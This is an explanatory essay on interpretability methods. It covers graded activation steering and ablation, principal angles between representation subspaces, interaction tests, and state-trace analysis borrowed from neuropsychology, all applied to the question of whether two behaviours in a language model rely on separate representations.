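# Graded Ablation and Steering as a Test of Whether Neural Network Representations Are Separate

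## Directions, subspaces and interventions of adjustable strength

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns an input into an output, and researchers can change these numbers while the network runs. Adding a chosen pattern to them is called activation steering, and removing a pattern is called ablation. Neither changes the trained weights. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, use both as experiments. For example, if a behaviour disappears when they remove a pattern, the pattern probably helped produce it.

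The inference gets harder with two behaviours. Suppose a researcher removes the pattern associated with refusing harmful requests from a language model. The model stops refusing, but it also begins to agree with users who are plainly wrong, which is called sycophancy. Refusal and sycophancy may rely on some of the same internal machinery, or they may be separate and the removal damaged something that both need. The researcher can instead remove a tenth of the pattern, then half, then all of it, and measure sycophancy at each step. Whether the resulting curve can distinguish these explanations depends on exactly what she removes and on what "the same machinery" means.

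### Activations and directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at every layer and for every token position, a vector h of d numbers, its activation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe these vectors as a residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. One layer does this:

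h̃ = h + Attn(h), then h_next = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

Attn is attention, which moves information between token positions, and MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. Both read the residual stream by taking weighted sums of its coordinates and write to it by adding a vector. That vector stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write to entirely different parts of the space and never interact. Elhage and colleagues also point out that no coordinate of the stream is special, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read and write it to match, and get the same outputs. So it makes more sense to look for meaning in directions (unit vectors in any orientation)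 than in individual coordinates.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions, and this counts against the strong version. The weak version is close to unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always exclude a feature that doesn't fit after the fact. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. A claim that two representations are separate should be equally specific.

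The commonest way to find a direction is the difference of means. The researcher collects activations on prompts that show the concept and on prompts that do not, averages each set, and subtracts:

v = mean of h with the concept − mean of h without it

Dividing v by its length gives a unit vector u. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) notes that the "without" set can hold either the opposite of the concept or an arbitrary mixture of other material. These choices can give different vectors, so "the refusal direction" is always relative to the sets being compared.

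A linear probe is another way to find a direction. It is a classifier that computes w·h + b and predicts from the result whether the concept is present. Its weight vector w has d entries, like v, but it is not an estimate of v. In the standard textbook case that *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses for comparison, the best probe is w = Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. If a concept moves only the first of two coordinates, so v = (1, 0), and the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.5 between them, then w points along (1, −0.5), about 27° away from v. The probe uses the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first, so ablating along w would also change the second coordinate, which the concept does not affect.

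Some behaviours need more than one direction. A subspace is the set of all combinations of several directions, and its rank k is the number of independent directions in it. A d × k matrix B represents the subspace, with perpendicular unit vectors as its columns. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, build such subspaces from matched pairs of prompts, one that elicits a behaviour and one that suppresses it. They subtract the activations within each pair, centre the differences, and keep the k directions along which the differences vary most. These directions therefore describe how pairs depart from the average difference, and the subspace need not contain the average difference itself, which is the difference-of-means vector.

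### Three adjustable interventions

Steering adds a multiple of a vector:

h′ = h + s·v

The multiplier s is the steering strength, and a negative s pushes activations away from the concept. Every activation moves by the same amount, whether or not the concept was present in it. Doubling v and halving s gives the same intervention, so a value such as s = 2 means little until researchers put strengths on a common scale.

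Partial ablation removes a fraction f of whatever component the activation has along u:

h′ = h − f(u·h)u

At f = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at f = 1 its component along u is removed completely. For example, if h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), removing half the component gives (1.5, 4) and removing all of it gives (0, 4). An activation with no component along u doesn't change. Ablation therefore tests whether the network uses the component already present, while steering tests how the network would respond to more of it.

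The formula also applies when f is greater than 1. At f = 2 the example becomes (−3, 4), a mirror image of the original. *Centered Ablation* (2026) gives the squared length of the ablated vector as the original squared length times 1 − f(2 − f)κ², where κ is the cosine of the angle between h and u. Here κ = 0.6, so the length falls from 5 to 4 at f = 1 and returns to 5 at f = 2. The shrinkage matters because transformer layers rescale their input before using it. If a layer scales (0, 4) back up to length 5, the second coordinate rises from 4 to 5, although the ablation changed only the first.

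For a subspace of rank k, the corresponding operation is

h′ = h − f·B(Bᵀh)

Any set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same subspace gives the same result. A researcher can adjust the strength of the intervention by holding k fixed and raising f, or by holding f at 1 and removing more directions.

Ablation and vector subtraction also tend to act in different places. Following common practice, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, ablate at every layer but subtract a vector at only one, in both cases at all token positions. Ablating at every layer stops later layers from writing the component back, but it also makes the intervention much broader than its formula suggests, which complicates any comparison between a value of f and a value of s.

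The dose of an intervention is its size in stated units, whether that size is s, f or k. A dose-response curve plots a measured outcome against the dose.

### Angles between subspaces

The angle between two directions measures how close they are, and its cosine is the dot product of their unit vectors. For example, if u_A = (1, 0) represents behaviour A and u_B = (0.6, 0.8) represents behaviour B, the cosine is 0.6 and the angle is about 53°.

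Comparing two subspaces requires a list of angles, called the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) notes that the number of zero angles is the number of dimensions the subspaces share, and that the subspaces are orthogonal exactly when every angle is 90°. In practice, a computer multiplies the two basis matrices to get B_AᵀB_B and finds its singular values, which are the cosines of the principal angles.

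*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives a small example in three dimensions. One plane contains the first two axes, and another contains the first axis and the vector (0, 1/2, √3/2). The product of their bases is a 2 × 2 matrix with 1 and 1/2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the principal angles between the planes are 0°, along the line they share, and 60°.

Geometric overlap condenses the list into one score. Sharma and colleagues define it as the average squared cosine,

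overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_m) / m

where m is the smaller of the two ranks. The two planes score (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, and the directions u_A and u_B score 0.36. Orthogonal subspaces score 0 and identical ones score 1.

Subspaces arranged in different ways can have the same score. In four dimensions, two planes that meet at about 38° in both principal angles also score 0.625, even though they share no line. A single direction inside a plane scores 1, even though the plane contains other directions. Low scores are common by chance in large spaces. Two random subspaces of rank k in d dimensions have an expected overlap of k/d, which is about 0.0005 for k = 2 and d = 4,096. Near-orthogonality on its own is therefore poor evidence that training separated two representations.

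A more basic difficulty is that angles depend on how one measures length, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in detail in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Suppose we replace every activation (x, y) with (x − 0.75y, 1.25y). This leaves u_A unchanged and sends u_B to (0, 1), at a right angle to it. The change loses no information, and later layers could undo it exactly, but the overlap drops from 0.36 to 0. A similar change of coordinates can make any two non-parallel directions orthogonal. Such changes can alter principal angles, but they always preserve ranks and the number of dimensions in which two subspaces intersect. Some theorists respond by choosing the measure of length to suit the concepts. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the best-known choice, the causal inner product, under which concepts that do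 not logically interfere are orthogonal. That may well be the right measure, but an angle computed with it can hardly serve as independent evidence that the concepts are separate.

### Three meanings of "separate"

Researchers who call two representations separate may mean that the angle between them is large, or that a linear probe can read each one without interference from the other. They may instead mean functional separateness, where intervening on one does not change behaviour that depends on the other.

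*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of functional separateness. If v_A represents attribute A, and attribute B could in principle vary independently of A, then adding s·v_A to an activation must leave the probability of B unchanged, for every activation and every positive s. Because the condition covers all strengths, it predicts that the whole dose-response curve for B is flat.

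Two concepts can be read separately even when the angle between their directions is small. With u_A = (1, 0) and u_B = (0.6, 0.8) as before, a probe with weights (1, −0.75) responds to A and gives zero for B, while a probe with weights (0, 1.25) does the reverse. Two concepts with an overlap of 0.36 can thus be read separately with perfect accuracy, and so could two with a much higher overlap, though noise would do more harm. If the later layers read the stream through these same weights, adding or removing u_A will not disturb B, and the two concepts are functionally separate. Perpendicular directions, however, can still give related readings. In a proof in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024), the activation is a random point on a sphere. Its first two coordinates are perpendicular, but a large value in one forces a small value in the other.

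Being able to read information from a network's activations is also only weak evidence that the network uses it. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a network forms a linear representation from the claim that it uses one, and a probe supports only the first. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls readable but unused information "epiphenomenal", meaning that it is present in the activations but has no causal connection to the output. If A's representation is epiphenomenal, removing it changes neither behaviour A nor behaviour B, and the lack of change in B can look like separateness. A cross-effect (the change in the other behaviour) of zero is therefore informative only when the self-effect (the change in the targeted behaviour) is clearly not zero.

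Perpendicular directions are not necessarily functionally separate. If u_A and u_B are perpendicular, removing u_A leaves the component along u_B unchanged at the point of intervention, but later computation can still combine the two. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the components along u_A and u_B. When a and b are both 1, the neuron outputs 1. Removing u_A sets a to 0, so the output falls to 0 even though b is still 1. Any behaviour that runs through this neuron therefore depends on both directions, whatever the angle between them.

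Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter test for such cases. They call two directions representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer they examine. This catches downstream effects that feed back into one of the two directions. But the test still measures activations, and it could miss the effect of the neuron above if that neuron writes its output elsewhere. Checking whether behaviour B has changed therefore requires measuring the behaviour itself.

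### Why one ablation is not enough

Most ablation experiments compare an intact network with one from which a component is wholly missing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, object that a deletion is a single point. They are concerned with components that seem to compensate when another is gone, and a deletion cannot show whether such a component switches on at some level of loss or responds in proportion all along. The objection carries over to cross-effects. Here are two invented curves for a score on behaviour B as a researcher removes A:

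| Fraction of A removed (f) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual response | 100 | 85 | 70 | 55 | 40 |
| Threshold response | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |

Testing only f = 0 and f = 1 gives 100 and 40 in both cases, so intermediate doses are needed to distinguish them. One would expect a steady decline if B's machinery takes a weighted sum that includes some of A's direction. A sudden drop suggests a network that keeps working until the loss reaches some threshold and then fails.

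The scoring can also cause the drop. Sharma and colleagues measure a decision margin, the log-probability of one fixed answer (such as "refuse") minus that of its alternative ("comply"). If this margin falls in a straight line from +2 at f = 0 to −3 at f = 1, a plot of it shows a gradual response. But a researcher who records only which answer is more probable would see no change until the order flips at f = 0.4, and would report a threshold.

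## What overlap and separation predict for a sweep

### One sweep gives one slope

In the simplest case, behaviour B depends on the activation h only through a weighted sum w·h, where w is the direction that later layers read. A researcher removes a fraction f of the component along a, the unit direction for behaviour A. The score for B becomes

w·h′ = w·h − f(w·a)(a·h)

This is a straight line in f, and its slope is minus the product of w·a and a·h. The researcher wants to know w·a, the alignment between B's reader and A's direction. But the slope also depends on a·h, the amount of A's direction that this prompt produced. A reader barely aligned with a very active direction can therefore give the same slope as a reader well aligned with a less active one. For example, an alignment of 0.1 with an amount of 20 gives a slope of −2, and so does an alignment of 0.5 with an amount of 4.

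Let b be the unit direction for behaviour B, and let the cosine c between a and b be 0.5. Suppose a prompt gives a·h = 4 and b·h = 3, and B's reader lies along b, so w = b. The score for B is then 3 − 2f, which falls from 3 to 1 as the fraction f of a that the researcher removes rises from 0 to 1.

Two doses determine a straight line. Testing eleven values of f averages out noise and could reveal a bend, which would mean that the system is not linear. If the line is straight, extra doses cannot separate w·a from a·h, but measuring a·h can. If a second prompt has a·h = 1, its slope should be −0.5, and dividing each prompt's slope by its own a·h gives −0.5 for both prompts. Steering can also separate the two factors, because adding s units of a changes the score by s(w·a) whatever the prompt contains.

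In this example, w·a equals the overlap between a and b only because the reader lies along b. Suppose instead that a and b are perpendicular and B's reader uses both, with w = 0.5a + b and a constant of −2 added to w·h. With the same a·h and b·h, the score is again 3 − 2f. A sweep over A therefore gives the same numbers whether B's direction overlaps with A's or B's behaviour uses two perpendicular directions, one of which is A's.

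Overlaps of this size occur in language models. *ORBIT* (2026), which introduces a method for steering several attributes at once, reports a cosine of −0.45 between the directions for a concise and an expert tone at one layer, and 0.46 between casual and empathetic. If each tone's score were read along that tone's direction, adding one unit of "expert" would lower the "concise" score by 0.45, and adding one unit of "empathetic" would raise the "casual" score by 0.46.

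### A late onset does not mean less overlap

Researchers often record a behaviour as present or absent. If B appears only while its score is above a threshold T, it disappears at

f* = (w·h − T) / ((w·a)(a·h))

In the example, a threshold of 2.5 gives f* = 0.25 and a threshold of 1.5 gives f* = 0.75, although the overlap is 0.5 in both cases. A behaviour that survives until three quarters of A is removed therefore doesn't necessarily share less with A than one that fails after a quarter is removed. A behaviour with less overlap can even fail first. One with a cosine of only 0.25 to A, a starting score of 2.6 and a threshold of 2.5 fails at f = 0.1.

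Simulations with small networks show the same effect. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained a network with 100 hidden units on regular and irregular input-output pairs, some shown 20 times as often as others, and then removed more and more of its connections. The pairs that were furthest above the threshold for a correct answer after training tended to fail last. All the pairs used the same hidden layer, so the order in which they failed reflected how far above the threshold each one started.

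In language models, the onset can move even when the direction and the weights stay fixed. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, applied the same steering vector in ordinary chat and in an agent setting, where the model uses tools to work through a task. The dose that gave half the maximum effect rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent setting for a Llama model, but fell from 33.0 to 20.6 for a Qwen model.

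Pinto also tested the usual summary, the effect in one setting divided by the effect in the other at a single dose. For the Llama model, this ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 depending on the dose, so the same vector could look almost inert in agents or slightly stronger there than in chat. The ratio crossed 1 in all five comparisons that Pinto scored this way. A ratio of cross-effect to self-effect at one dose also depends on the dose chosen. Pinto recommends comparing the positions of the curves on the dose axis instead. This avoids choosing an arbitrary dose, but the formula for f* shows that a curve's position still depends on the starting score and the threshold as well as on alignment.

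### Two doses at once

A second intervention can separate cases that a single sweep confuses. Suppose the researcher removes a fraction f of a, and then a fraction g of whatever component along b remains. The first step has already changed that component from b·h to b·h − fc(a·h), so the score becomes

w·h − f(w·a)(a·h) − g(w·b)(b·h) + fgc(w·b)(a·h)

The last term is an interaction, and without it the two effects would add up. When a and b overlap, removing some of a also removes some of b, which leaves less for the second ablation to remove. When a and b are perpendicular, c = 0 and the term is zero.

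Here are the scores for the two cases that gave the same single sweep, the overlapping pair with w = b and the perpendicular pair whose reader uses both directions:

| Fraction of b removed (g) | Pair | f = 0 | f = 0.5 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Overlapping | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | Perpendicular | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Overlapping | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Perpendicular | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | Overlapping | 0 | 0 | 0 |
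| 1 | Perpendicular | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The two pairs give the same scores whenever only one direction is ablated, but different scores whenever both are. The interaction is the score with both directions ablated, minus the two scores with one ablated, plus the intact score. At full doses this is 0 − 1 − 0 + 3 = 2 for the overlapping pair and −2 − 1 − 0 + 3 = 0 for the perpendicular pair.

We can also estimate c from the grid. The slope of the sweep over b alone is −3 and b·h is 3, so w·b = 1. Dividing the interaction of 2 by (w·b)(a·h) = 4 gives c = 0.5, which is the correct value.

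A researcher who has both vectors can compute their cosine directly. The behavioural estimate is still useful as a check on the linear account, and it is more informative when the two ablations happen at different layers. If the layers in between act as a matrix M, b·(Ma) replaces c in the interaction term. The grid then measures how much of A's direction those layers have converted into B's, which cannot be determined from the angle between a and b.

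The interaction can be zero even when a and b overlap, if w·b = 0 or a·h = 0. It can also average to zero if a·h is positive on some prompts and negative on others. The researcher should therefore confirm that ablating b changes behaviour B and that a is active on the prompts used.

The order of the two ablations also matters. Removing b before a changes the interaction term to fgc(w·a)(b·h), and the final score in the example becomes −1.25 instead of 0. Once b is gone, subtracting the remaining component along a pushes the activation to the negative side of b. Removing a first has the same effect along a, leaving a component of −0.5.

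*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard way to remove both completely. If the rows of a matrix V are the directions, the part to subtract is

Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁺V h

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. The middle factor corrects for the overlap between the rows, and the result has no component along either direction. This is a better way to delete a pair of representations, but it merges the two doses into one, so it cannot reveal an interaction.

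Varying two steering strengths over a grid also cannot distinguish overlap from separation in the linear case. Adding s units of a and t units of b changes the score by s(w·a) + t(w·b), which has no interaction term, whatever the angle between a and b.

### Nonlinear scores can imitate or hide the interaction

The example neuron in the previous section computes max(0, a + b − 1). Removing either of two perpendicular components, or both, lowers its output from 1 to 0. The interaction is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, although the overlap is zero.

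Converting scores to probabilities can have a similar effect. Suppose two perpendicular directions each contribute 2 to a model's log-odds of refusing, and the intact log-odds are 3. Removing one direction leaves 1 and removing both leaves −1, so the effects add exactly. The refusal probabilities are 0.95, 0.73 and 0.27, which give an interaction of −0.24. If the intact log-odds were 1, the interaction would be +0.24, so the sign depends only on how readily the intact model refuses.

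A threshold can hide a real interaction. When the researcher removes half of each direction in the overlapping pair, the four scores are 3, 2, 1.5 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the behaviour survives in every condition and the measured interaction is zero. With a threshold of 2.5, it survives only in the intact network, and the measured interaction is 1.

The result the researcher would expect without an interaction also matters. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026) points out that simple addition makes little sense for drug combinations, because inhibition can't exceed 100% and two strong effects could add up to more than that. Pharmacologists often use Bliss independence instead, which multiplies the fractions of the response that remain after each drug. If one drug leaves half of a response and another leaves two thirds, together they should leave one third.

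Applying this rule to the table reverses the conclusion. Removing half of a leaves two thirds of the score and removing half of b leaves one half, so Bliss independence predicts a score of 1 when both are half removed. The overlapping pair scores 1 and so shows no interaction, while the perpendicular pair scores 0.5 and so shows one. Anyone who analyses the logarithm of a positive score also switches to this rule, perhaps without noticing.

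Intermediate doses help distinguish overlap from nonlinearity. In the linear case the interaction must grow in proportion to f × g, so the overlapping pair gives 0.5 when both fractions are one half and 2 when both are 1. Thresholds and probability curves usually break this pattern, but multiplication doesn't. If a later layer multiplies the components along two perpendicular directions, its output is proportional to (1 − f)(1 − g), and the interaction is still exactly proportional to f × g. Transformers contain many such multiplications, in attention and in gated MLP layers. The best safeguard is to compute c from the vectors and check whether it predicts an interaction of the observed size. Any excess must come from how later layers combine the two directions.

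### Double dissociations

Neuropsychologists have argued for decades about a similar inference from pairs of brain-damaged patients with opposite deficits. In one pair that Bullinaria describes, a patient known as PW could read 67% of concrete words (such as "table") but only 13% of abstract ones (such as "justice"), while another, CAV, could read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Many researchers have taken this pattern, called a double dissociation, as evidence that the brain has separate modules for the two tasks.

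Neuropsychologists look for two patients with opposite impairments because one patient's impairment is easy to explain without separate systems. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Walking and running use the same knee, but running demands more of it.

In a language model, the equivalent would be that ablating a harms behaviour A more than B, while ablating b harms B more than A. The worked example shows this pattern, even though a and b have a cosine of 0.5. If A's reader lies along a, ablating a removes all of A's score and two thirds of B's, while ablating b removes all of B's score and 38% of A's. A double dissociation in this relative sense, which many neuropsychologists accept, is therefore compatible with considerable overlap.

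Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, make the more general objection that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. This can happen when two tasks depend on one resource in different ways, so that light damage impairs one task more and heavy damage impairs the other more.

For example, Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, trained a neural network to pronounce 20 concrete and 20 abstract words by way of their meanings, and then removed random connections at five sites. After they removed 5% of the connections at one site, the network read 89% of concrete words and 83% of abstract ones. After they removed 70% at the same site, it read 12% of concrete words and 22% of abstract ones. The gaps are modest, but they run in opposite directions, even though only the proportion of connections removed changed.

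### State-trace analysis

State-trace analysis, which the psychologist Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, is designed to avoid this trap. The researcher plots the score on one task against the score on the other, with one point for each experimental condition, and leaves the dose off the plot. As *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* explains, if a single underlying variable drives both scores, every point must lie on one line, straight or curved. If several variables drive them, some points will very probably fall off that line.

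The usual version of the test assumes that each score only rises or only falls as the underlying variable increases, so the line must also only rise or only fall. Dunn and Kirsner call a violation of this a reversed association, in which the two scores rise together between some conditions but move in opposite directions between others.

A major advantage of the method is that researchers can score a behaviour as log-odds or as a probability without changing the result, since converting one to the other preserves the order of the points. Ordinary dissociations are more sensitive to the choice of scale. According to *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, many of the dissociations that psychologists had used as evidence for several processes depended on assuming a linear relation between the underlying variable and the score, and disappeared under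 state-trace analysis.

This test needs sweeps of at least two interventions, plotted together. When a researcher varies only f, every score is a function of f, so plotting any two scores against each other traces one curve however many representations the network contains. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings*, a study of face recognition, makes the general point that several underlying variables behave like one if a single input controls them all.

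In the worked example, sweeping a moves the scores for A and B in a straight line from (4, 3) to (0, 1), and sweeping b moves them in a straight line from (4, 3) to (2.5, 0). The lines separate immediately. When A's score is 2.5, B's score is 2.25 on the first line and 0 on the second, and no single variable could produce both pairs of scores. The two endpoints also give a reversed association, because both scores fall between the intact network and (2.5, 0), but A's score falls while B's rises between (2.5, 0) and (0, 1).

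So the test rejects the hypothesis that A and B are the same representation, even though their directions overlap. The rejection would be just as firm if the directions were perpendicular. State-trace analysis can rule out complete sharing, but it can't measure how much is shared.

A broken line can also have other causes. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* notes that the scores may not be monotonic. Steering effects that reverse at high strengths would violate the monotonicity assumption in this way. General damage from ablation could also break the line. If ablating a also makes the model less coherent, coherence is a second underlying variable and can move points off the line even if A and B are not separate.

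No interpretability paper appears to have applied state-trace analysis to steering or ablation. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. The researchers zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in a single matrix, in five language models of about a billion parameters each, and scored the outputs for 21 symptoms of human language loss. Damaging attention produced a different mixture of symptoms from damaging MLP layers. The difference was small, but it remained when they compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms overall. This resembles finding two different scores for B at the same score for A, and suggests the damage varied along more than one dimension.

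### Two dimensions without two modules

Plaut and Shallice did not carry out a state-trace analysis, but they report enough data to try one. In their network, a direct pathway runs from spelling through an intermediate layer to meaning, and a separate "clean-up" loop then corrects errors in the meaning. These are some of the average accuracies after damage to the first stage of each:

| Site of damage | Connections removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
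|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pathway | 10% | 75.0% | 50.8% |
| Direct pathway | 25% | 44.2% | 21.3% |
| Clean-up loop | 25% | 71.4% | 71.2% |
| Clean-up loop | 50% | 43.5% | 56.4% |

At either site, accuracy on both concrete and abstract words falls at every step as the damage increases, so each sweep on its own is consistent with a single underlying variable. The two sweeps together are not, because when accuracy on concrete words is about 44%, accuracy on abstract words is 21% in one sweep and 56% in the other. The table also shows a reversed association, since accuracy is lower on concrete words and higher on abstract words in the last row than in the first.

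Yet concrete and abstract words each use both pathways, in different proportions, and neither kind has its own module. Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words more features of meaning, so the clean-up loop repairs them better. The loop helps less with abstract words, which rely more on the direct pathway. Plaut re-examined this network in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) and concluded that the specialisation behind the double dissociation does not correspond transparently to the network's structure.

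Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the dispute is mostly about terminology, because the two pathways clearly contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and whether to call them modules is a matter of definition. This seems right, and it applies to language models too. If sweeps over a and b break the state-trace line, at least two things inside the model affect the two behaviours in different proportions. This doesn't show that one of them is the representation of A and the other the representation of B.

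A double dissociation can also arise by chance. Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network with no intermediate layer. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, abstract words usually suffered more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. A researcher who picked one copy that did worse on abstract words and one that did worse on concrete words would find a double dissociation, even though the same set of connections was damaged in both. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports a similar result in a network with a single mechanism, and attributes the apparent dissociations to the tails of a bell curve.

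Bullinaria found that such accidents become rarer as networks grow, because each connection then contributes little to the output. Large language models should therefore be less prone to them when researchers remove connections at random. But interpretability researchers usually choose the directions they ablate, and anyone who tries hundreds of candidates and reports the most selective pair is picking out extreme results, which may be accidents too.

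Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot reliably reveal cognitive structure in general, and that each case has to be judged alongside other evidence. Plaut and Shallice had such evidence from inside the undamaged network. Concrete words drove most of the clean-up units close to fully on or fully off, while abstract words tended to leave them near the middle of their range. This supported their explanation that the clean-up loop matters more for concrete words.

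## Why steering effects rise, level off and reverse

If a score is a weighted sum of activations, each extra unit of steering changes it by the same amount. Language models rarely behave like this over a wide range of strengths. The effect usually grows and then levels off, and sometimes it reverses, so that strong steering produces less of a behaviour than moderate steering. A model with only one steering direction can produce a reversal, so a reversal alone doesn't show that a second representation takes over at high strengths.

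### One direction, many tokens

Taimeskhanov and colleagues show this in a simplified language model. The model looks up a vector h for each context (the text so far) and multiplies it by a matrix W to get one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model has no attention, no later layers and no normalisation.

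The theory treats each concept as a set of tokens, such as the lowercase letters, and no token belongs to two sets. Every context contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after any other context. The theory also assumes that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly.

The steering vector v is the difference of means, and adding s·v to h adds s·Wv to the logits. Under these assumptions, the entry of Wv for a token z is, apart from a constant shared by all tokens,

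M(z) = mean of log p(z) over contexts with the concept − mean of log p(z) over contexts without it

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M(z) the token's log-odds, although it compares two sets of contexts rather than a token with its alternatives. It is positive for every token in the target concept, and zero or negative for every other token. Since adding to a logit multiplies the exponentiated value, the steered probability is

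p_s(z) = p(z)·exp(s·M(z)) / (sum of p(z′)·exp(s·M(z′)) over all tokens z′)

This invented example has three tokens, "glad", "ecstatic" and "table". The first two belong to the target concept, joy, and the prompt makes "table" by far the most likely next word.

| Steering strength (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table" (M = 0) | 90.0% | 73.9% | 42.6% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
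| "glad" (M = 1) | 9.0% | 20.1% | 31.5% | 26.8% | 13.8% | 5.7% |
| "ecstatic" (M = 2) | 1.0% | 6.1% | 25.9% | 59.8% | 83.7% | 93.9% |
| Either joy word | 10.0% | 26.1% | 57.4% | 86.7% | 97.5% | 99.6% |

As steering strength increases, the probability of "glad" rises from 9% to about 32% and then falls. At first it rises at the expense of "table", but the probability of "ecstatic" grows faster and eventually lowers both of the others. The example includes no mechanism that counteracts the steering or switches on only at high strength.

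The theorem generalises this. The slope of a token's probability, as s increases, is

p_s(z) × (M(z) − M̄(s))

where M̄(s) is the average log-odds of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token therefore gains probability as long as its log-odds are above the average. But the average itself keeps rising, because steering moves probability towards tokens with high log-odds. (Its slope is the variance of the log-odds, which can't be negative.) Each token thus has exactly one peak, at the strength where the average overtakes it. In the example this happens to "glad" at about s = 2.25. The only exceptions are the tokens with the highest log-odds, which always rise, and those with the lowest, which always fall.

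Tokens outside the target concept therefore peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it, because their log-odds are lower. It also follows that the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities changes linearly with s. In the example, log(p("glad")/p("ecstatic")) starts at 2.2 and falls by 1 for each unit of s, with no bend at the peak. A researcher who suspects that a reversal comes from competition between tokens can check by plotting the log-ratio instead of the probability.

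### Whole concepts

The bottom row of the table keeps rising even after "glad" begins to fall. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that F, the total probability of the target concept's tokens, always does this. They show that log(F/(1 − F)) rises at a rate equal to the average log-odds inside the concept minus the average outside it. If that rate were constant, F would follow an ordinary S-shaped (sigmoid) curve, which is a shifted and rescaled tanh. In the example, the rate changes from 1.1 to almost 2, which stretches parts of the S but doesn't make it turn back. So if the total probability of a steered concept reverses in a real model, the cause must be something this theory leaves out.

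Other concepts can behave differently. If every token in a concept has lower log-odds than every token outside it, the concept's probability falls throughout. If a concept contains neither the highest nor the lowest log-odds, its probability goes to zero at both extremes, so it must peak somewhere in between. (The paper's discussion describes such a concept as returning to its unsteered value, but the limit in the theorem is zero.)

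This makes cross-effects harder to measure. The strict definition of functional separateness requires a flat curve for behaviour B at every strength. But in the example, "table" falls from 90% to 13% at s = 3, even though its log-odds are zero, because the joy words gain probability. If the 90% were instead divided between "table" at 60% and "chair" at 30%, both with log-odds of zero, both would lose most of their probability, but "table" would remain exactly twice as likely as "chair" at every strength. If behaviour B is the choice between "table" and "chair", steering towards joy has no effect on it, which can be seen from the ratio but not from the raw probabilities.

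Park and colleagues had predicted on theoretical grounds that concepts other than the target stay constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different assumptions and to their own definition of concept probability. They add that sampling can make a concept's frequency look constant when it is changing. For example, if the frequency rises tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1% of completions, a few hundred completions at each strength will usually contain no instance of the concept.

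### The cost to other predictions

Cross-entropy is the average of −log p for the tokens that actually come next, so lower values mean better predictions. In the simplified model, steering with a small s raises it by

½ × s² × (variance of M, averaged over contexts)

Cross-entropy has no term proportional to s because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, where the slope is zero. In the three-token example, cross-entropy rises by 0.0006 at s = 0.1 and by 0.0025 at s = 0.2, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the increase. The probability of a joy word grows roughly in proportion to s over the same range. Low steering strengths therefore change the target most for a given loss of accuracy. However, a real model is not perfectly trained, and on some kinds of text the slope at zero could be positive or negative.

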